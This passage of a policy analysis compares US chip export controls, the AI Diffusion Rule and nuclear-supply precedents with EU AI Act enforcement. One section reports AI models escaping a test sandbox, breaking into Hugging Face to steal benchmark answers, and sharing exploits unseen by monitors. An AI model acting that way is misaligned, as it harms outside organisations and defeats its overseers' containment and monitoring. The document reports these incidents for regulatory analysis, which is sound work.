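The gap in models is much smaller than the gap in chips. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap between American and Chinese models at 6% in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave a figure of about 3%.

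The gap looks larger when measured in time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind because of export controls and American efforts to stop Chinese developers from training on American models' answers.

Both measures can be right. If the best model scores 95 out of 100 on a test and its rival scores 92, the gap is about 3%, but the rival may need many months to gain those three points. Percentage gaps also shrink as the leading models approach a test's maximum score, even if they are pulling ahead on harder tasks.

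A small gap between American and Chinese models doesn't prove that chips matter little, because Chinese developers trained with smuggled, rented and legally bought American chips, and some learned from American models. If the United States closed those routes, the gap could grow. But a regulator trying to prevent dangerous uses may care more about what a model can do than about its rank, and a model nine months behind the leaders has most of the capabilities that worried governments nine months earlier.

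### Whether the controls slowed China or built its chip industry

Supporters say the controls have slowed China, and the compute figures give them a strong case. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI compute at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that their share had been falling. Leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described shortages, according to the Hudson Institute. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that until 2028 or 2029, China could not make as much computing power in a year as three million H200s would provide.

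Critics reply that the controls gave China's chipmakers the customers they lacked. Before 2022, a Chinese internet company had little reason to buy a slower Chinese chip with worse software when it could order from Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chip production sped up as the controls tightened. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028.

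The timing is weak evidence for the critics, because China set up its main national semiconductor fund in 2014, five years before Huawei's listing. The critics are more convincing on why private companies started to buy Chinese AI chips, which the fund can't explain. Epoch AI doubts that Huawei will catch up but thinks Chinese developers could help it improve by finding faults in its software, as American developers did for Nvidia.

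Both sides are probably right about different controls. Limits on finished chips gave Huawei customers, while limits on lithography machines and memory restricted what it could sell them. If so, a ban on Nvidia chips alone would lose its effect fairly quickly, and the limits on lithography machines and memory make the ban last.

The first evidence of whether the controls still bind should come in 2027, once Huawei has used up its foreign memory. If its output falls to around 1% of Nvidia's, as Epoch AI expects without foreign memory, the controls on inputs are still working and much of Huawei's recent growth came from stockpiles. If its output keeps doubling with Chinese memory, Chinese suppliers are replacing foreign memory faster than most forecasts assume.

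Researchers could also compare tools and chips that the United States restricted with similar ones that it did not, where China subsidised both equally. If Chinese firms gained ground faster in the restricted products, the controls probably helped them, because subsidies alone would have produced similar gains in both.

The most direct way to tell whether Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips because they are good enough or because there is no alternative would be to see what the companies buy when they can freely choose between Huawei and Nvidia. The H200 licences might have shown this in 2026, but Beijing's import restrictions removed that choice. Private orders placed before the restrictions, or Chinese companies' purchases for their data centres abroad, would provide the evidence.

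## Whether export controls have carried safety rules

The American controls on Huawei and on Chinese AI developers aim to keep chips from a rival. The United States could use the same leverage on friendly buyers, who might accept rules on building or running AI safely in return for chips. It came closest to trying this with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which attached conditions to chips going almost anywhere.

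Conditions against theft or diversion keep chips and models with the recipient that the government approved, while conditions against dangerous behaviour change what the recipient's AI does, for example by requiring tests for help with biological weapons. A recipient can meet one kind of condition without meeting the other, because vetted staff in a well-guarded data centre can still run a model that nobody has tested.

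### Three tiers of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to any country, and the country's tier determined how hard the licence was to get.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
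| 2 | Most others, including India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | About 49,900 Nvidia H100s per country through 2027, or more under certain conditions |
| 3 | China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau | Normally none |

A Tier 2 government could double its country's allocation by giving Washington assurances. A company in a Tier 2 country could apply to become a "validated end user", which would let it install up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by 2027. According to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), BIS set these company limits about a year behind the cluster sizes it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

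American cloud companies with validated status had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one Tier 2 country. A company with a million chips could therefore install only 70,000 in Malaysia. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there to exceed the limit.

The rule put ten EU members in Tier 1 and left Poland and the Baltic states in Tier 2, although the same AI Act applies in all of them. A country's AI safety law had no bearing on its tier. Gibson Dunn explain that the US government didn't think any Tier 2 country's export controls on chips matched its own.

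### Nineteen conditions for data centres

Validated end users had to meet 19 conditions. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, gives them in full in its copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). The table groups the main conditions by purpose.

| Purpose | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| Keep track of chips | Report installations twice a year, secure shipments and dispose of old chips safely |
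| Keep China out | Avoid ties to Chinese military and intelligence bodies, and stop depending on Chinese AI chips and network equipment |
| Protect models from theft | Store weights on dedicated machines, limit how fast data can leave them, vet staff and have no windows in server rooms |
| Keep the most advanced training in Tier 1 | Get permission before training a controlled model elsewhere |
| Prevent abuse by users | Make sure that nobody uses the chips for weapons programmes, censorship or unlawful surveillance |

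Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the rule as offering chips to those who accept "safety and security mitigations". But none of the 19 conditions required anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities, add safeguards or report when a model behaved dangerously.

The ban on censorship and unlawful surveillance came closest to a safety rule. It covered how people used AI, and a company that broke it could lose its validated status and its chips. But it addressed deliberate misuse of a working system and wouldn't have helped against a model that did something harmful nobody had asked for.

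Protecting weights also has a safety benefit, because a thief could remove a model's safeguards. The EU's code of practice asks developers to protect weights for that reason. But this protection does nothing about a dangerous model that its rightful owner controls.

An American company with a validated data centre in Malaysia could take a model trained with 10²⁶ operations and retrain it there with up to a quarter as much compute, without asking BIS for permission. That is 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, two and a half times the amount at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk. Even if the retraining improved the model's hacking skills, the rule would not require a test afterwards.

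### The control on model weights

The rule also created export control classification 4E091 for the weights of the most capable closed models, those trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Sending such weights to a company based outside Tier 1 required a licence that BIS would normally refuse. The control also applied to models trained abroad on chips under American jurisdiction, which Gibson Dunn thought would include nearly all closed models trained at that scale.

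The control was narrower than the June 2026 order against Anthropic. Foreign customers could still use a controlled model over the internet, and companies from Tier 1 countries could give their permanent foreign employees access to the weights. To restrict Anthropic's models, the government sent a private letter instead of relying on 4E091, which was still in the regulations.

Two exemptions show that 4E091 had little to do with dangerous behaviour. It didn't apply to weights published for anyone to download, or to a closed model trained with less compute than it would take to match the best published one. If matching the best published model took 4 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ would be exempt. The threshold would therefore rise whenever anyone, including a Chinese developer, published a stronger model, whether or not that model was safe.

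This makes sense as a rule against theft, since nobody needs to steal what they can download, but it would be backwards as a safety rule. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that developers can't recall published weights and that users can retrain a model to get around its safeguards. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's judgement that the economic and social benefits of letting developers publish weights outweighed the dangers for the time being.

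The exemptions would have mattered more with each new open model. In June, Uren (2026) wrote in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had closed the gap with the frontier. If he is right, 4E091 would have covered few models by then.

### Twenty-two months without enforcement

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, calling it "ill-conceived and counterproductive". According to Kharon, the department also argued that the rule would have undermined relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the guidance BIS issued at the same time on chip diversion, training AI models and using advanced Chinese chips.

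In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect despite the announcement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. BIS had sent a replacement to the White House for review that February but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

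The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) finally removed most of the rule on 19 November 2026, as part of its new restrictions on remote access. Morrison Foerster lists 4E091 among the parts removed, while the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips stayed. BIS justifies the new restrictions partly by the risk that AI could help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, but a Chinese-owned company can't avoid the restrictions by testing its models.

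For 22 months, the most detailed conditions the United States has ever attached to AI chips were law but not binding rules, because nobody lost anything by ignoring them. That period also provides no evidence of how Tier 2 countries would have responded to such conditions.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

Two days after Commerce abandoned the rule, President Trump and the UAE's president announced a 5-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi. The White House said the UAE would bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and guard against diversion. The UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those in the UAE.

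In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and Humain, a state-backed AI company in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met security and reporting requirements. The department's announcement didn't list these requirements and didn't mention safety tests.

An earlier deal, Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42 in April 2024, came closer to carrying safety rules. The companies said a binding agreement, backed by assurances to the US and UAE governments, committed them to the secure and responsible development of AI. They didn't release the text, so outsiders couldn't tell whether "responsible" meant a duty to test models or just a general promise. G42 published a safety framework for advanced models in February 2025. But it had promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024,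 along with 15 other companies, many of which needed no export licence for their chips. The framework is therefore weak evidence that chip supply made G42 more careful.

The Gulf deals show that buyers will accept expensive terms. A government that can get a buyer to pay for data centres in another country could probably also get it to pay for safety tests. Washington still has the opportunity to try, because the November 2026 rule restored the earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

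### Checking where a chip is

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. The Diffusion Rule had already called for some data-centre companies to show how they could verify that their chips were still in the right country, and suggested measuring how quickly the chips responded to nearby secure servers.

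The method depends on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a chip answers a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres round trip, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres and can't be in China. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because a busy network could also cause the delay. Each chip would also need a secret key to sign its answers, since smugglers have copied serial numbers from one machine to another.

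Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had built optional software of this kind. Customers may not welcome it. Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips had any.

Location checks guard against diversion, because they show where a chip is but not what it is computing. They could still support a safety rule. In the Megaspeed case, tens of thousands of chips may have gone to users who had never agreed to any conditions. Regular location checks would have exposed any such diversion much sooner.

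### The nuclear precedent

Supporters of supply conditions often cite nuclear exports, and people in government have made the comparison too. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026) describes one such speech, given in the same month as the Anthropic order.

India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. Under guidelines it adopted in 1992, members are to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that accept full-scope safeguards, with an exception for the five recognised nuclear powers. Under these safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects all of a country's nuclear material, including any that the country produced itself.

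An equivalent condition for AI would be much broader than anything in the Diffusion Rule. A company that bought Nvidia chips would have to submit for testing every advanced model it built, even those it trained on Huawei chips.

Under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, American companies can't export reactors or fuel to a country until it has signed an agreement with the United States. In these "123 agreements", the buyer promises to protect the supplies from theft, to ask for American consent before reprocessing the fuel or passing it on, and not to use the supplies for explosives. If a non-nuclear state tests a bomb, the United States can demand its supplies back.

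Such pressure has worked several times. In 1976, South Korea gave up its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant after the United States threatened to withhold financing for a reactor, though Washington also hinted that the military alliance was at stake. In its 2009 agreement, the UAE promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess fuel, and it now runs four power reactors. Saudi Arabia resisted making the same promise for years.

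There have been serious failures too. Iraq had accepted full-scope safeguards but ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Pakistan built its enrichment plant from designs stolen in the Netherlands and parts bought from European companies. In 2008 the suppliers exempted India from their own main condition at the urging of the United States, which wanted closer ties and nuclear trade. Supplying civilian technology may itself have helped some countries towards a bomb. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received peaceful nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes.

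The precedent also has less to do with safety than its admirers suggest. Full-scope safeguards are meant to stop governments from making bombs and do little to prevent reactor accidents. Governments dealt with accidents mainly through the 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety, under which they review one another's reports and face no penalties. Nuclear suppliers controlled what buyers built, which chip suppliers haven't done, but left everyday reactor safety mostly to the countries that ran the reactors.

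### How far the comparison holds

Conditions on nuclear exports worked poorly while buyers could find another supplier. In 1978 Congress made full-scope safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, which ended American fuel shipments to India's Tarapur plant. France took over as supplier in 1982, and India kept its unsafeguarded facilities. Avoiding the condition became harder only when the other exporters adopted it in 1992. The United States has more leverage with chips than it had with nuclear fuel, because Huawei has few chips to spare for export. American terms on AI models are easier to avoid, because a buyer who rejects them can download a Chinese model.

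A reactor also keeps its owner dependent on a supplier, because it usually needs new fuel every one to two years. Chips need no such deliveries, so the closest equivalent to refuelling is rented compute.

Inspectors can count chips, just as they can weigh uranium and plutonium, but they can't tell from the outside whether a chip is helping to design a nerve agent or translating a novel. Enriched uranium is easier to judge because it has few uses and inspectors know which enrichment levels are alarming. An AI inspector would have to examine the model itself, and the IAEA's methods offer little help with that.

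The IAEA also has an agreed quantity to look for, 8 kilograms of plutonium, which it treats as roughly enough for one bomb. Inspectors plan their work to avoid losing track of that much. AI has no comparable figure. *Beyond the Binary* found no commonly adopted standard even for when a developer may safely publish a model, which is one of the simpler questions a safety condition would have to answer.

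### Trading chips for safety commitments

Gibson Dunn describes the Diffusion Rule as an attempt to use the lead in computing power "as a point of leverage" over AI developers abroad. Plans such as Chips for Peace would use that leverage to secure safety commitments. The best argument for them is that tests cost little compared with chips. At $40,000 each, 35,000 chips cost $1.4 billion, so a $14 million testing programme would add 1%. The leverage may also be temporary, and a government that waits until Huawei has chips to export will win fewer concessions.

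Opponents reply that every condition makes buyers less willing to choose American chips. Suppose an Indian cloud company would gain $500 million a year by using Nvidia's chips instead of the best substitute, and that American security conditions cost it $400 million. It would still be better off with Nvidia if a safety condition cost another $50 million, but not if it cost $150 million. If better Chinese chips cut Nvidia's advantage to $420 million, even the $50 million condition would lead the company to choose the substitute. The American government would then have to give up either the safety condition or part of its protection against smuggling, and so far it has always given priority to preventing smuggling.

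CSIS thought the Diffusion Rule's conditions were already too heavy. It warned that Tier 2 countries might jointly develop AI systems that depended less on the United States, and that the exemption for published weights would push them towards open models, where China is the leading contributor. A safety condition could make both outcomes more likely, although much of the resentment CSIS expected came from the caps, which implied that countries would stay a generation behind however well they behaved. A country that could earn more chips by testing its models might resent the condition less.

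A condition requiring tests before training would also have little effect in Tier 2. Few companies there train models near the frontier, and many of the chips going to the Gulf will run American models whose developers have already tested them. Requiring data centres to refuse large customers who run untested models, or models with their safeguards removed, would have more effect, and data centres already have to investigate who their customers are.

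The history of nuclear exports supports the warning that buyers may switch suppliers. In 1974 the United States stopped guaranteeing fuel for new foreign reactors because it was running short of enrichment capacity, and the next year Brazil ordered reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany. Supplier countries reduced this problem by agreeing on common export conditions, and China joined their group in 2004. Once Huawei can export chips in large numbers, a safety condition on Nvidia's chips will work only if China puts a similar one on Huawei's.

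## Which stages of AI development each kind of rule can reach

Export controls apply before a developer trains a model, while the EU's strongest powers apply once the developer sells the finished model. A model can do harm between those stages. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped and broken into another company's systems.

### From buying chips to serving customers

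A developer acquires chips, trains a model, tests it and uses it internally, releases it, and runs it for customers. The table shows what the EU can do to an American developer at each stage, and what the United States can do as a chip supplier and as the developer's home government.

| Stage | EU, through its market | United States, through chip exports | United States, as home government |
|---|---|---|---|
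| Acquiring chips | Has no say over purchases abroad | Knows who buys exported chips, can refuse a licence and can prosecute violators | Can demand records, but doesn't license purchases at home |
| Training | Is entitled to notice of a model that will pass 10²⁵ operations, and can fine a provider that sells in the EU | Knows who holds exported chips but not what they train, and can stop new shipments | Can demand records and pass laws, and California requires large developers to publish a safety framework |
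| Internal testing and use | May have no power before release, though lawyers disagree | Can't see the tests, and can at most cut off compute | Can use hacking and consumer-protection laws, and California requires summaries of risks from internal use |
| Release | Can evaluate the model, restrict sales in the EU and fine the provider | Has no direct control | Can request a delay or forbid release, and can prosecute a developer that disobeys |
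| Use by customers | Can demand incident reports and withdraw the model from the EU | Can end access to rented chips abroad, but can't switch off chips a developer owns | Can order the developer to cut off users, including foreigners |

The EU can influence training and testing indirectly, because a developer that wants European customers must assess a model's risks and document how it did so. It loses this influence over a model that the developer never sells in Europe, such as one it trains only to write its own code. The AI Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only internally, unless they are essential to a product or service it supplies to others or they affect people's rights. A model that writes the code for ChatGPT might be essential in that sense, but this is unclear.

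The home government can act at every stage, and it doesn't always need a formal order. DW reported that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6's launch until July at the US government's request.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full abilities on ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it never intended to release. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a program for installing software packages. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, might have the answers to the test, then broke into its production database and took the answers.

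Chip controls had no bearing on this because OpenAI wasn't exporting chips. A chip supplier would have seen only an American company using computers it was allowed to use. Even a licence condition requiring secure testing would have worked only if someone reported the breach.

Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* describes a conference talk in which OpenAI staff said that several copies of OpenAI's models had shared exploits through an internal message board. The monitoring system meant to detect such behaviour missed it, and staff learned of it about two months later through an unrelated outage. A regulator relying on the developer's reports would have learned of it at least as late.

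Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. Google said in September that a Gemini model had done the same to three companies, as Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

### Whether the AI Act applied

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. Küsters thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls under this exemption, because the test was internal and the prototype was unreleased. Küsters also reads the duty to report serious incidents as covering only models already on the market.

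Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, agrees that the Act doesn't cover testing. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

Their argument is stronger for the prototype than for GPT-5.6 Sol. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that Sol was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI had to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI could reply that it tested a version with weaker safeguards than the one it sold. The dates could also matter, because GPT-5.6 went on sale only in July and OpenAI has a better claim to the exemption for any test before then.

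An unnamed Commission official gave Euronews a broader theory, under which the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing but could if a model escaped and affected the EU market. Hugging Face has European customers. The Commission compares the incident to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

That comparison fits the Act's wording poorly, though it explains why a regulator would want to act. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for use in the EU as part of a business, and OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face by breaking into its database. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials of a system outside the laboratory, not for escapes.

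The Commission has a better argument if it focuses on OpenAI's risk assessment. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess the dangers of developing them as well as of selling and using them. A company with such a model on sale might therefore have broken the Act by testing it in a poorly secured environment, even if the escape itself was exempt. This argument would still not cover a model that its developer never sells.

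OpenAI could also object that the Commission had no power to fine it until August, after the break-in. OpenAI notified the EU of the break-in under the Act, according to a report linked from Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That does not clearly show that OpenAI thinks the Act required it to, because a company may notify a regulator as a precaution.

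### American law during testing

American authorities could act without deciding whether the models were on the market. On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to Axios reporting summarised by Bot Mutiny. A legal nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

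California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of these risks. But the law treats a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it kills or injures someone, so it may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face.

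The home government's advantage at this stage is therefore mostly potential. It can already subpoena records and apply ordinary criminal law, but neither federal nor California law sets a standard for how securely a developer must contain a model during a test.

### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but asked developers of models with systemic risk additional questions about their duties under Article 55. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

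The Commission didn't name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright. The Commission didn't send them to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

On 9 October Virkkunen met the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. She said the requests asked, among other things, whether developers run models in environments the models can't escape (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) named OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the Commission's inquiries. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered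 these insufficient.

A second round of questions followed. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* explains that the office asked both companies for:

- every instance in which a model had breached containment
- any effects on the EU
- the changes they had made to their risk assessments, safety and security

According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. 黃 (2026) reports in *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* that the second set of replies arrived on 24 November, but that a Commission spokesperson declined to say how many incidents they covered.

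Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. In its first four months with enforcement powers, the AI Office had therefore not announced any compulsory evaluation, restriction or fine for either company, or found that either had broken the Act.

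Four months without a fine is not unusual for a new EU law. France's data-protection authority fined Google €50 million about eight months after the GDPR took effect. But slow enforcement matters more for AI, because a developer may release several new models while the office examines an incident involving an old one. In June, by comparison, the US government got Anthropic to switch off two models within hours.

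### A small office with a large job

The AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Other counts are close. Virkkunen told Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, that the AI safety unit had more than 40 people (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit that evaluates models at 36 people.

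The Commission has proposed another 38 posts for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Even if all of them went to the safety and compliance teams, those teams would have 110 people, well below the 160 that Pour Demain recommends for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The shortage probably matters less for requesting information than for checking it. The developer does most of the work of answering a questionnaire, but testing whether the answers are true requires people who can run difficult evaluations and recognise when a model is behaving differently because somebody is testing it.

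### Calls for stronger enforcement

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil-society groups urged the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She recommended that the office focus its limited staff on the few providers with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident.

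In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent EU leaders an open letter, summarised by Uuk, calling on the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines and removal from the market. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined the appeal. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also lists an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen among those unhappy with enforcement, and describes complaints about its pace and resources.

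The Commission has good reason to be careful about punishing OpenAI for the escape itself. If it relied on the broad theory about effects on the EU market and lost in court, other developers would know that it could not regulate their internal tests. It could avoid much of that risk by evaluating the models OpenAI and Anthropic already sell in Europe. The testing exemption does not cover those models, and an evaluation could show whether the safeguards the companies describe work.

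Küsters suggests that the Commission could use guidance or the code of practice to explain how developers should report accidents in pre-release tests. Aviation offers a precedent, since its independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. Guidance would be quick, but it couldn't create a duty that the Act excludes, so closing the gap for unreleased models may require new rules.

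A liability law could also reach the testing stage. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discuss harm during testing and the gaps left when the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive. If lawmakers wrote a new directive to cover unreleased models, a company in Hugging Face's position could seek compensation without showing that the model was on the market. Developers would then have a financial reason to secure their tests, but only if victims found out who had attacked them.

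### What chip sellers and cloud companies can see

A chip seller knows who bought its chips, and perhaps where they are, but not what they compute.

Cloud companies know more, because they can measure how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how much power and network capacity the chips use. They can use these measurements to calculate the most computing the customer could have done, but not to determine what it was for.

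A Chinese-owned start-up that rented 757 H200s, just below the threshold in BIS's November rule, would reach the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 193 days. At full speed, the chips perform about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, but training runs usually achieve well under full speed, so this estimate assumes 40%. BIS's threshold limits how much computing power a customer has at one time, while the Act's concerns the total used to train a model, so a developer could stay below the first and still pass the second by training for longer.

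The cloud company would see 193 days of heavy use, but couldn't tell from its billing records whether the start-up had trained one large model or ten small ones. If the start-up split the work between two providers, neither would see the total. If a developer uses its own data centre, there is no cloud company to observe it.

### Proposals for monitoring compute

The US government has tried to collect this information before. In an October 2023 executive order, President Biden told the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies report when foreign customers trained very large models. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 that would also have made cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities. In September 2024 it proposed requiring American developers to report quarterly on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. It had not finalized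 either rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

BIS's November 2026 rule revives part of the idea through ownership checks and monthly reports, but these are more useful for identifying Chinese ownership than for finding dangerous training runs.

The EU's notification rule is more direct. Developers must notify the Commission of very large models within two weeks, but the figures come from the developers. The November open letter calls on the EU to build its own capacity to verify claims about compute and evaluation results. The European Commission has made a useful start by recruiting experts in compute measurement to the Scientific Panel, but advisers can't check a figure without access to the developer's records or machines.

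Some researchers would have the chips keep records. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system with three parts:

1. Chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights in their memory.
2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the data and settings.
3. Inspectors repeat small parts of the run to check that the record really produces the weights behind the fingerprints.

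Governments would also have to track chips from the factory, because a developer could otherwise train a model on chips that inspectors didn't know about. The smuggling estimates for China suggest how hard this would be. Shavit's system is still a research proposal, and developers would have to accept modified chips and inspections of their trade secrets.

Such a system could verify a rule about training, but it would have done little to stop the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models were already trained, and the computing power they used to attack the platform was part of a test OpenAI had started. Detecting an escape requires monitoring a model's actions and network connections while it runs. Only the developer, or someone with access to the developer's systems, can do that.

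## What happens when the other side retaliates

If a rule could cut a company off from a market or its supply of chips, the company's government can threaten the country that made the rule, and it can target a different industry. When the EU tried to charge foreign airlines for their emissions, China held up orders for European aircraft.

| Dispute | Who imposed the rule | What the other side did | Who gave way | Main reason |
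|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline emissions, 2012 | EU | The US Congress passed a law against compliance, and China held up Airbus orders | EU | Large members feared for Airbus and for London's air traffic |
| Siberian pipeline, 1982 | United States | European governments told companies to fulfil their contracts | United States | Penalties also hurt American companies, and Washington was divided |
| Iran sanctions, 2018 | United States | The EU forbade European companies to comply | European companies | They had more to lose in America than in Iran |
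| Affiliates rule, 2025 | United States | China restricted rare earths worldwide | Both | Each could disrupt the other's industry |
| Nexperia, 2025 | Netherlands | China blocked exports of the company's chips | Mainly the Netherlands | Carmakers were running short |
| Digital rules, since 2025 | EU | The US government threatened tariffs and chip restrictions | The EU, in part | Disputed |

### Europe's charge on foreign airlines

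The EU's emissions trading system makes companies hold an allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. From 2012 it was to cover flights into and out of Europe, whatever the airline's nationality. An airline flying from Chicago to Paris would need allowances for the whole journey, not just the part over Europe. Vihma and van Asselt (2014), in *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, estimate that the allowances would cost only one or two euros per passenger on an overseas flight, because the EU gave most of them away.

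American airlines challenged the EU's aviation emissions scheme at the European Court of Justice and lost. The court's adviser, Juliane Kokott, reasoned that the EU was only counting emissions over the Atlantic when an aircraft used a European airport, not telling pilots how to fly over the ocean. The AI Act similarly takes account of training done abroad when a developer sells the model in Europe.

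Governments then intervened. China and India told their airlines not to comply without permission, and Russia denied Finnair new flight permits. The US Congress's *European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act of 2011* (2012) required the transport secretary to forbid American airlines to take part if he found a ban would serve the public interest. An airline under such a ban would have had to break either American or European law.

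China also suspended orders for Airbus aircraft. Airbus's chief executive, Tom Enders, valued the orders at $12 billion and said at least 2,000 jobs were at risk, according to Arab News. In September 2012 a British minister called the threat a "clear and present danger" to the company's orders, according to VoxEU.

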